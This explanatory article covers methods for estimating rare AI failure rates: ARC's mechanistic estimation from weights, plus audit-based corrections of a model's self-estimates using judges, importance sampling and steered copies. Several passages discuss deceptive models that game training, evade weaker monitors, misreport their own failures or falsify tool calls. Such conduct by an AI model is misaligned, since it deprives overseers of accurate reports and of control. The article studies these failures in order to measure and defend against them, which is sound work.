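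The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters, handles sequences of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They understand parts of it, such as a neuron that approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. They used what they had learned to build a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they could not use this partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

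Sampling is hard to match here because it takes so little compute. Ten thousand runs of this tiny network estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and the approximations in a partial explanation can easily add up to a larger error. ARC would regard a method that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough, even though a model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger.

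A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claimed to have solved the 432-parameter network with a private tool, calculating an accuracy of 0.953019 from the weights, and reported exactly the same figure from sampling. An estimate made independently of the sample should differ slightly from the sampled figure, which has some random error. Agreement to six decimal places suggests that the calculation used the same sampled inputs. If so, it may describe the network's errors correctly, but it isn't a mechanistic estimate of how often they occur.

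### An independent estimator can still be wrong

Estimating a model's behaviour from its weights prevents the model from giving a flattering answer about itself, but the estimate may rest on a bad assumption. ARC demonstrates this with a two-layer network. Let h be a function that equals 1 for half of all inputs, in a pattern too complicated for the estimator to analyse. The first layer takes an input x and passes on both x and h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1.

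An estimator that models one layer at a time estimates 0.5. After the first layer, it records h(x) as a coin flip unrelated to x, because it can't represent the connection between them. It then treats the h(x) computed at the second layer as another independent coin flip, and two independent coin flips match half the time. If an output of 1 is a failure, the network fails every time, but the estimated failure rate is 50%.

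The error can be far larger when failure requires many things to happen together. In another of ARC's examples, a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If each extreme has a probability of 1 in 100 and all 20 are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single feature of the input causes all 20, the probability is 1 in 100.

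The layer-by-layer method approximates at each layer and assumes that the resulting errors are unrelated, but layers that do similar calculations will tend to produce related errors. People make the same mistake when they assume that separately written programs fail independently. An estimator can therefore be independent of the model's aims and training and still make errors that are correlated with each other.

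Modelling all the layers together would fix the h(x) example, since the estimator could account for both layers computing the same thing. But ARC found another problem with any method that describes activations by a probability distribution. Suppose half the functions in some family never fail, the other half fail on exactly one of N inputs, and there is no quick way to tell them apart. A sensible estimate of any one function's failure rate is 1/(2N). If the distribution includes only activations that real inputs could produce, it amounts to a set of inputs, and the estimate will be zero unless that set contains the failing input. If it also includes impossible activations, a network that checks its own calculations for consistency can make the estimate badly wrong. ARC therefore expects to work with summary statistics such as cumulants instead of a full distribution.

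### Advice about what the model has learned

For trained networks, ARC plans to keep the estimator fixed and give it *advice*, a formal description of the structure that training has created. In the h(x) example, the advice would include the fact that both layers compute h. The estimator would then use one coin flip for both values and get the correct answer of 1. For a large model, the advice could be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable to people.

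ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any network, some piece of advice no longer than roughly the network itself would let a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. To keep the advice from simply stating the answer, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and requires good estimates on average over randomly chosen contexts. For the coding assistant, c might be the project and x the task. Advice of limited length can't list a failure rate for every possible project, so it has to describe something more general.

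An estimator that only matches the accuracy of sampling is not good enough for rare failures. If a model fails with probability p, an estimate from N runs has an expected squared error of about p/N. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. With a failure rate of one in a million and 10,000 runs, its squared error is 100 times smaller than that of sampling. ARC expects that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have so much structure to exploit. Useful estimates of rare failures depend on this expectation, which is not part of the principle itself.

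ARC proposes finding the advice with a second algorithm that runs alongside training and records each piece of structure as it forms. If this algorithm took as much computation as the training, it would double the total. Studying only the finished weights might not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input. A trained network could in principle be scrambled this way, but the second algorithm could record the structure before it was hidden.

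Advice brings back some dependence on the studied model, though less than a self-estimate has. The model doesn't write the advice, and the estimator's rules are fixed beforehand. But the estimate is only as good as the advice, which describes what the model has learned. ARC hopes to find such descriptions by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains the model. If that search concentrates on what matters for ordinary performance, it could miss a mechanism that operates only in rare situations, where the developer most needs the advice.

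Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked why a model that had learned to game its training wouldn't learn to game the explanation too. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, replied that training on behaviour cannot distinguish two models that behave identically during training. A mechanistic estimate could, because it would also cover how each would behave outside training. He added that ARC would have to check its methods against a model that was trying to get a good score in order to take over. Nobody knows whether the methods would pass, because none yet exists for trained networks of any useful size.

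### Selectively chosen arguments

Even if every statement in the advice is true, the choice of which statements to include can mislead. The estimator does not look for arguments of its own. ARC compares it to a mathematical proof checker, a program that assesses the proof it receives and doesn't search for another.

ARC uses a simple sum to show how arguments should change an estimate. The sum adds up the sixth decimal digit of the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. An estimator that hasn't calculated any of the roots should guess 4.5 for each of the 20 digits, which makes its estimate for the sum 90. The digit for 101 is 5, so an estimator given that calculation should raise its estimate to 90.5. Given all 20 calculations, it would reach the exact answer, 78.

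Now suppose whoever supplies the calculations wants a low estimate. Eleven of the 20 digits are 4 or less, and they add up to 18. If the estimator receives only those eleven calculations, it will fill in 4.5 for each of the other nine digits and return 18 + 40.5 = 58.5. Someone who wanted a high estimate could submit the other nine calculations instead, and the estimator would return 109.5. Every calculation is correct in both cases, but both estimates are further from 78 than the original guess of 90.

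A developer could do the same with a failure rate, for example by running the search for advice ten times with different random seeds and publishing the lowest estimate. This could happen without anyone making a false statement or the model having aims of its own.

ARC doesn't think the estimator needs to verify its advice. If the algorithm that produces the advice leads to accurate estimates on average over training runs, that accuracy is itself a guarantee. Some true advice is also impossible to verify quickly, such as a statement that the training process tried many sets of weights and kept an unusual one. But the guarantee only covers advice taken straight from that algorithm, so it doesn't apply if someone looks at the resulting estimates and then chooses among several pieces of advice.

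A version with verifiable advice would let the estimator run longer by a factor equal to the size of the network, which ARC doubts would be feasible. For a model with a trillion parameters, it would mean a trillion times as much computation. A safeguard that needs less computation would be to fix the search procedure and its random seed in advance, or to let a critic submit arguments too. In the square-root example, a critic who supplied the nine missing calculations would bring the estimate to exactly 78. With a large network, the critic would first have to find out what was missing.

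### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

ARC has looked for general rules that any good estimator of this kind should satisfy. One is the *principle of unpredictable errors*, which holds that an estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised that estimate.

ARC first tried to formalise this by having the estimator assess its own future estimates. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The condition is

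G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, let Π′ contain only the calculation for 101, so the current estimate is 90.5. Before we add the calculation for 102, the estimator's prediction of its updated estimate should also be 90.5. The digit for 102 is 4, so the estimate falls to 90, but Π′ gave no reason to expect a fall rather than a rise.

G appears inside itself, so the condition tests an estimator only against its own estimates. An estimator that always returns zero therefore satisfies it.

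ARC then tried an outside standard. Over some distribution of quantities Y, the true errors should average zero among all the cases where the estimator has the same information:

E[Y − G(Y | Π) | Π] = 0.

An estimator that always answered zero would fail this test unless the quantities averaged zero. But when the researchers applied this condition and related ones to two problems, they ran into obstacles even with small, simple sets of arguments. The problems were estimating the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables and estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is similar to the determinant but much harder to compute. The researchers rejected this approach and left open how to formalise the principle.

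A formal version would still need to account for how someone chose the arguments. A person who knew that a developer had submitted only the low digits would expect the estimate of 58.5 to be too low. The estimator lacks this information unless its input includes how the developer chose the arguments.

### What are the chances that it will work?

In August 2026, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the programme depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search comparable to training could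 explain what training produces. He thinks the second is less likely than not to be true.

A 10% chance may be worth pursuing, and Christiano presents the work as a backup in case more conventional methods fail. But a developer who needs a failure rate for a current model can't rely on this work. He says anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

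Christiano said the plan is unrelated to P = NP, after a commenter dismissed it as a bet on that conjecture, which holds that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve and which most computer scientists believe to be false. ARC accepts that accurate estimates are out of reach for arbitrary programs, and aims to use as much information as the training process used. Suppose a model fails whenever its input satisfies a long list of logical conditions. If the conditions were chosen at random, a simple formula for the average probability of satisfying them all gives a reasonable estimate. If training selected conditions that are unusually easy to satisfy, the training process contained information about that, and an estimator that followed the process could use it too. This answers the objection in principle, but it relies on the second bet.

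Another objection is that a model's weights can't determine whether its conduct is what people wanted, since that depends on their intentions and on what happens in the world. This objection applies to every estimator described here, because each needs a test C that defines failure. Christiano suggests estimating the chance that something would look badly wrong if people investigated. He concedes that this would miss a model that could hide the evidence from any investigation.

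The choice of C can also make a mechanistic estimate less independent than it seems. ARC's default proposal is to build C from a weaker, trusted model that has more time to examine each action and may question the studied model about it. If the studied model can take harmful actions that the weaker one could never recognise, even a perfect estimate of how often C flags a failure will miss those actions. C can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one harmless action in a million, a deceptive model that causes a catastrophe once in a billion test inputs will look the same as a harmless model.

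Other commenters asked whether the approach could handle models that keep learning after release, or many agents that interact over long periods. Both would complicate the calculation, since the weights or the inputs would change while the model was in use. Christiano thinks that if the programme is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, because its technical claims are now specific enough to test. One such test is the 432-parameter network, which anyone can download.

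## Can outside checks correct a self-estimate?

Nobody can yet calculate a large model's failure rate from its weights, so a developer who doubts the model's self-estimate needs another way to measure the estimate's error. One way is to label a random sample of outputs. The labels alone give a rough failure rate, and they also show how far off the self-estimate was on those outputs.

### The difference estimator

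Let g be the self-estimate for one output, such as the chance of failure that the coding assistant states after finishing a task. Let y be the ground-truth label, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The developer records g for N outputs, then audits n more and records both g and y for those. The *difference estimator* is

p̂ = (average of g over the N outputs) + (average of y − g over the n audited outputs).

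The method comes from survey statistics. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to predictions from any machine-learning system, and to other quantities such as medians and regression coefficients.

The estimator is unbiased because the errors in g cancel. On average, the first term equals E[g] and the second equals E[y] − E[g], so their sum is E[y], the failure rate p. This doesn't require g to be accurate, or its errors to be independent of the model's. If the assistant overlooks every false report that follows a timeout, g is too low on those tasks and y − g is too high by the same amount. On average, a random audit includes such tasks in proportion to how often they occur.

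Suppose the self-estimate averages 1% over 100,000 outputs. It also averages 1% over 2,000 audited outputs, of which 60 (3%) are failures. The corrected rate is 1% + (3% − 1%) = 3%, with a standard error of

√(Var(y − g)/n + Var(g)/N).

If g hardly varies between outputs, Var(y − g) is about 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029, and the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 2.3% to 3.7%. Without the audit, the developer would have had a wrong estimate of 1%, with a standard error of at most 0.03 percentage points.

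The audit must be a random sample of the outputs the estimate covers, rather than only the tasks users complained about. The developer must also fix g before the audit, because a probe trained on the audited outputs would fit them unusually well, making the correction too small.

An audit is more useful if the auditor chooses the sample after the assistant has finished the work. An assistant that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, but it can't behave better on the audited outputs than on the rest if nobody has chosen them yet. An audit of real work can therefore catch failures that never occur in testing, if they leave evidence the auditor can read.

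### What the self-estimate adds

In the example, the corrected rate is 3%, the same as the audit alone gives, so the self-estimate contributed nothing. A self-estimate can help when the audited sample differs by chance from the full set of outputs. If g had averaged 1.3% on the audited outputs, the sample would probably have contained a larger share of risky tasks than usual, and the estimator would have lowered the rate from 3% to 2.7%.

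This is an improvement only if a higher g really goes with more failures. A self-estimate that flagged a random 5% of outputs would raise the standard error from 0.38 to 0.62 points, so the developer would do better to ignore it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the self-estimate a weight, λ:

p̂ = (average of y over the audit) + λ × (average of g over the N outputs − average of g over the audit).

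With λ = 0 this is the audit alone, and with λ = 1 it is the difference estimator. Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. When N is much larger than n, the best choice is Cov(g, y)/Var(g), and the variance is then

(1 − ρ²) × Var(y)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between g and y. The audit alone has a variance of Var(y)/n, so the self-estimate reduces the variance by a share ρ². In practice the developer has to estimate the best λ from the audit, which makes little difference in large samples.

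Suppose g is a yes-or-no flag that marks 20 of the 2,000 audited outputs, and 15 of those are among the 60 failures. Then ρ is about 0.42 and ρ² is 0.18, so the 2,000 labels give the same precision as about 2,440 labels would without the self-estimate. Shared blind spots no longer bias the estimate, but they lower ρ, so the developer needs more labels for the same precision.

### A limit on the savings

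A better judge would save more labels, up to a limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies how far a model acting as judge can replace ground-truth labels. It treats the judge as a black box and assumes that the true marks and the judge's marks are yes-or-no, that the labelled and unlabelled outputs are independent random draws, and that the estimate must be unbiased. Under these assumptions, no estimator has a lower variance than the weighted one above, so a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a share ρ².

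The paper's main theorem covers judges whose marks agree with the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the studied model succeeds. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so using it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, however many outputs it marks.

Counting mistakes shows why. If the model fails on 60 of 2,000 outputs, the condition means that the judge misjudges at least 60. A judge that catches 40 of the failures misses 20, so it must also raise at least 40 false alarms. In general, the judge raises at least one false alarm for every failure it catches, so at least half its flags are wrong. The best such judge would catch all 60 failures and raise 60 false alarms, which gives a ρ² of 0.48.

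Dorner and colleagues also measured ρ for real judges on two benchmarks, the multiple-choice test MMLU and the chatbot test MT-Bench. The possible saving was below half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far smaller. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model, so it also applies to newer pairs.

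A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any labels. If 3% of outputs are failures, a judge that flagged a random 3% would get the failure rate exactly right and agree with the true marks 94% of the time. But it would save no labels, because its flags would be unrelated to the failures.

The theorem also applies to a model that judges itself, provided the condition on agreement holds. It limits the saving to at most half the labels, but the actual saving can be far smaller. Suppose a model marks its answers by answering again, and always gives the same answer. It never flags a failure, so its marks agree with the truth exactly as often as its answers are right. This meets the condition but saves no labels.

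The condition may not hold when checking is easier than doing the task. An assistant that knowingly skipped the tests may still be able to report that accurately, even though it failed at the task. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, using the judge can make the labels worth at most 2/ε times as many labels. In the example, the flags missed 45 failures and raised 5 false alarms, for a total of 50 mistakes, while the model failed 60 times. The ceiling is therefore 2.4, but the labels were worth only 1.2 times as many. A developer can make the same comparison with any audit.

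### Rare failures and guided audits

If the assistant fails once in 10,000 tasks, an audit of 2,000 outputs has an 82% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the difference estimator gives a rate close to zero with a tiny standard error, whatever the self-estimate was. The developer should instead report the upper bound for a sample with no failures, which is about 0.15%. If the audit contains a failure, the estimate will be around 0.05%, five times too high. The estimator is unbiased, but its estimate is almost never close to the true rate.

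Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to audits that give every output the same chance of selection. Importance sampling instead labels more of the outputs that seem likely to be failures, and the studied model can supply the risk scores. Each output is selected with probability π, which is higher for outputs with higher risk scores, and each failure found counts 1/π times. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model's uncertainty to decide which cases to label, and prove that their confidence intervals are valid whichever model they use. However, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy by giving some cases extreme selection probabilities.

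A guided audit is unbiased only if every failing output has some chance of selection. If the model scores timeouts as perfectly safe and the developer never audits them, the estimate leaves out every failure they cause. Giving timeouts a tiny chance of selection meets this condition but may not help much in a single audit.

Suppose 1,000 of a model's million outputs are failures, a rate of 0.1%. Half the failures are among the 10,000 outputs that the model scores as risky. The model misses the other half, which are scattered among the 990,000 outputs it scores as safe. The developer labels 1,900 of the outputs scored as risky and 100 of those scored as safe.

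The labels on risky outputs find about 95 failures, which represent 500. The other 100 labels have a 95% chance of finding none. The estimate is then 0.05%, half the true rate, with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, so the true rate is ten standard errors away. In the remaining 5% of audits, the labels include a failure from the blind spot, which counts as 9,900 failures and raises the estimate to about 1%, ten times the true rate. The average estimate over many such audits would be correct, but hardly any of the individual estimates would be close.

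Choi and Glynn (2025) describe the general problem in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. A poorly chosen sampling distribution may produce many failures with moderate weights and a well-behaved variance while missing the region where failures are most likely. They show that with too few samples, the method in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event. In the example, the smaller event is a failure the model had scored as risky. In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), Chatterjee and Diaconis call the estimated variance "fundamentally flawed" as a test of whether enough samples have been drawn.

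Let F be the distribution of failures in ordinary use, let Q be the distribution that the developer samples from, and let L be the average of log(F(x)/Q(x)) over failures. One rule puts the number of samples needed at roughly e^L, but it can mislead when there is a blind spot. In the example, it gives about 460 samples, although 2,000 usually miss half the failures. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) sets out the full theorem, which includes a further term for failures whose ratio F(x)/Q(x) is far above average. Half the failures in the example are of that kind.

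Giving every output a minimum chance of selection limits the damage if the interval also allows for the large weight of a rarely sampled failure. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes such a method for comparing two versions of a model. A judge chooses which of their disagreements look suspicious enough to label, but every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. Even an adversarial judge can then only waste labels, not invalidate the confidence interval. In the example, finding no failures in 100 labelled outputs shows only that fewer than about 3% of the supposedly safe outputs failed, so the upper limit on the failure rate should be about 3%, not 0.06%. Dividing the 2,000 labels equally between the two groups would typically lower that limit to about 0.4%.

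### Sampling from a steered copy of the model

Angell and colleagues use the studied model to generate failures instead of risk scores. Their method, presented at ICML 2026, estimates the chance of a harmful answer to a given request. They take the average activations on a set of unsafe examples, subtract the average on safe ones, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it writes. Each harmful answer x from this steered model then counts with weight

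(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the steered model).

Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but those answers may differ more from the original model's, which makes the weights vary more. To keep the two models close, the researchers mix some of the original model's next-token probabilities into the steered model's, and they can have the original model finish the answer after a certain number of tokens. They choose the settings by searching on 10% of the requests, then use the same steered model for every request.

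With 1,000 steered samples per request, most estimates agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. For probabilities around 1 in 10,000, 500 steered samples could be enough. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, tested on sets of 20 leading questions. It helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer. This 10- to 20-fold reduction is much larger than a judge can provide in a uniform audit, though it applies to samples from the model and not only to labels.

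The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answer. No direct count therefore confirms estimates such as the 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for one of Llama's answers, although the method would be most useful for estimates that low.

The method depends on the studied model because it needs the model's weights and uses the model's own probabilities to weight the answers. Using those probabilities is fairly safe, since the researchers compute them directly instead of asking the model for them. Using a steered copy to find the failures is riskier, because if steering doesn't make some kind of harmful answer more common, that kind stays rare in the sample. Mixing in the original model makes such an answer possible, but it may still not appear in 1,000 samples.

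In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then made insecure code common again by reversing the changes that fine-tuning had made to the model's token probabilities. In one test, the model had to write code that compared two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time, and it failed if it used an ordinary equality test. On short expressions like this, where failures take a single form, reweighting was the most accurate of the methods compared. On longer functions, failures took several forms that the altered model did not always reproduce, and the reweighted estimate was sometimes far from the true rate.

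Reichherzer and colleagues' alternative uses the probabilities of the failures they sampled to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as they undo the reversal, then extrapolates to the fine-tuned model. Their full method came within a factor of three of direct counts on 37 of 41 targets, and with about 1,000 labels it could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. But the extrapolation assumes the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling linearly, and a developer can't confirm this without the direct count the method is meant to replace.

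Other methods avoid steering but still need guidance towards failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers whose internal representations suggest a coming failure. This improved on plain sampling, although a failure that begins like an ordinary answer would presumably receive few samples. Searching for inputs that cause a failure has a similar weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that, for the rarest targets, importance sampling over inputs often finds no such inputs and estimates the probability as zero.

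All these methods also need a way to decide which outputs are failures. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges, and they note that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge does not detect. They tested single replies from models that don't reason at length first. To apply the method to a coding assistant, a developer would also have to simulate the projects and users that the assistant responds to.

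### Measuring shared errors

An audit can also show where the studied model and its self-estimate are both wrong. Before anyone labels the outputs, the developer should save the self-estimates and divide the tasks into groups that might matter, such as those whose tests timed out. An outside estimator, perhaps a simple program that searches the logs for warning signs, should flag the same number of outputs as the self-estimate. The person who labels the outputs should not see either set of flags.

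For the 2,000 audited outputs, the results might look like this:

| Tasks | Audited | Failures | Caught by self-estimate | Caught by outside estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests timed out | 100 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| All others | 1,900 | 30 | 14 | 5 |

The self-estimate is wrong on 50 of the 2,000 outputs, or 2.5%. If its errors were independent of the model's, it would be wrong on one or two of the model's 60 failures, but it is wrong on 45, so the two sets of errors are strongly correlated. This is weak evidence of a shared misunderstanding, because any estimator that rarely flags anything will make most of its mistakes on failures.

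The outside estimator is a fairer comparison because it flags as many outputs as the self-estimate. Both catch 15 failures in all, but the outside estimator catches 10 of the 30 that follow a timeout, while the self-estimate catches one. So the self-estimate has a particular weakness with timeouts, which it shares with the model, beyond any difficulty they pose for every estimator.

A developer who searches through enough groups will find a gap like this by chance, so they should check it with a fresh audit. If the audit sampled risky outputs more heavily, they should weight each output in the table by 1/π. They should also repeat the measurement after each update to the assistant.

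The developer can use these results to improve the next estimate by labelling more timeouts and correcting the self-estimate separately in each group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate, and has a version that allows for differences between groups. But a table like this needs enough failures in each group. With only three, a miss rate of 50% would have a standard error of nearly 30 points.

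### When the auditor relies on the model

All these corrections require labels that don't depend on the studied model. Let y′ be the label that an auditor gives with the model's help. The average of the difference estimator is then

E[g] + E[y′ − g] = E[y′],

which is the share of outputs that the auditor would call failures. The errors in g still cancel, but the auditor's errors remain.

Suppose the auditor reads the assistant's summary of each log instead of the log itself, and so misses the same 29 timeout failures as the self-estimate. The audit finds 31 failures instead of 60. The corrected rate is 1.55%, with a standard error of less than 0.3 points, and more labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. The self-estimate also looks more accurate than it is, with ρ² rising from 0.18 to 0.36, because the auditor agrees with it on the failures both missed.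 The table would show only one failure after a timeout, which the self-estimate caught.

An outside check may also depend on the model in less obvious ways. An auditor might run tests that the assistant wrote, or read a transcript that the assistant could alter, as OpenAI's agents did when they falsified tool calls. Some evaluations also treat a model's labels as ground truth. In the code-quality evaluation described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. All its agents and judges also came from one model family.

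A developer can still use model-assisted labels by treating them as another estimate that needs an audit. Suppose people label a random 200 of the 2,000 outputs using the raw logs, without the model's help. The average of y − y′ over those 200 corrects the 1.55%, just as the original audit was supposed to correct the self-estimate. The standard error would be about 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the 200 labels alone. But those 200 labels must be independent of the model, so the logs have to come from a system that the assistant cannot edit.
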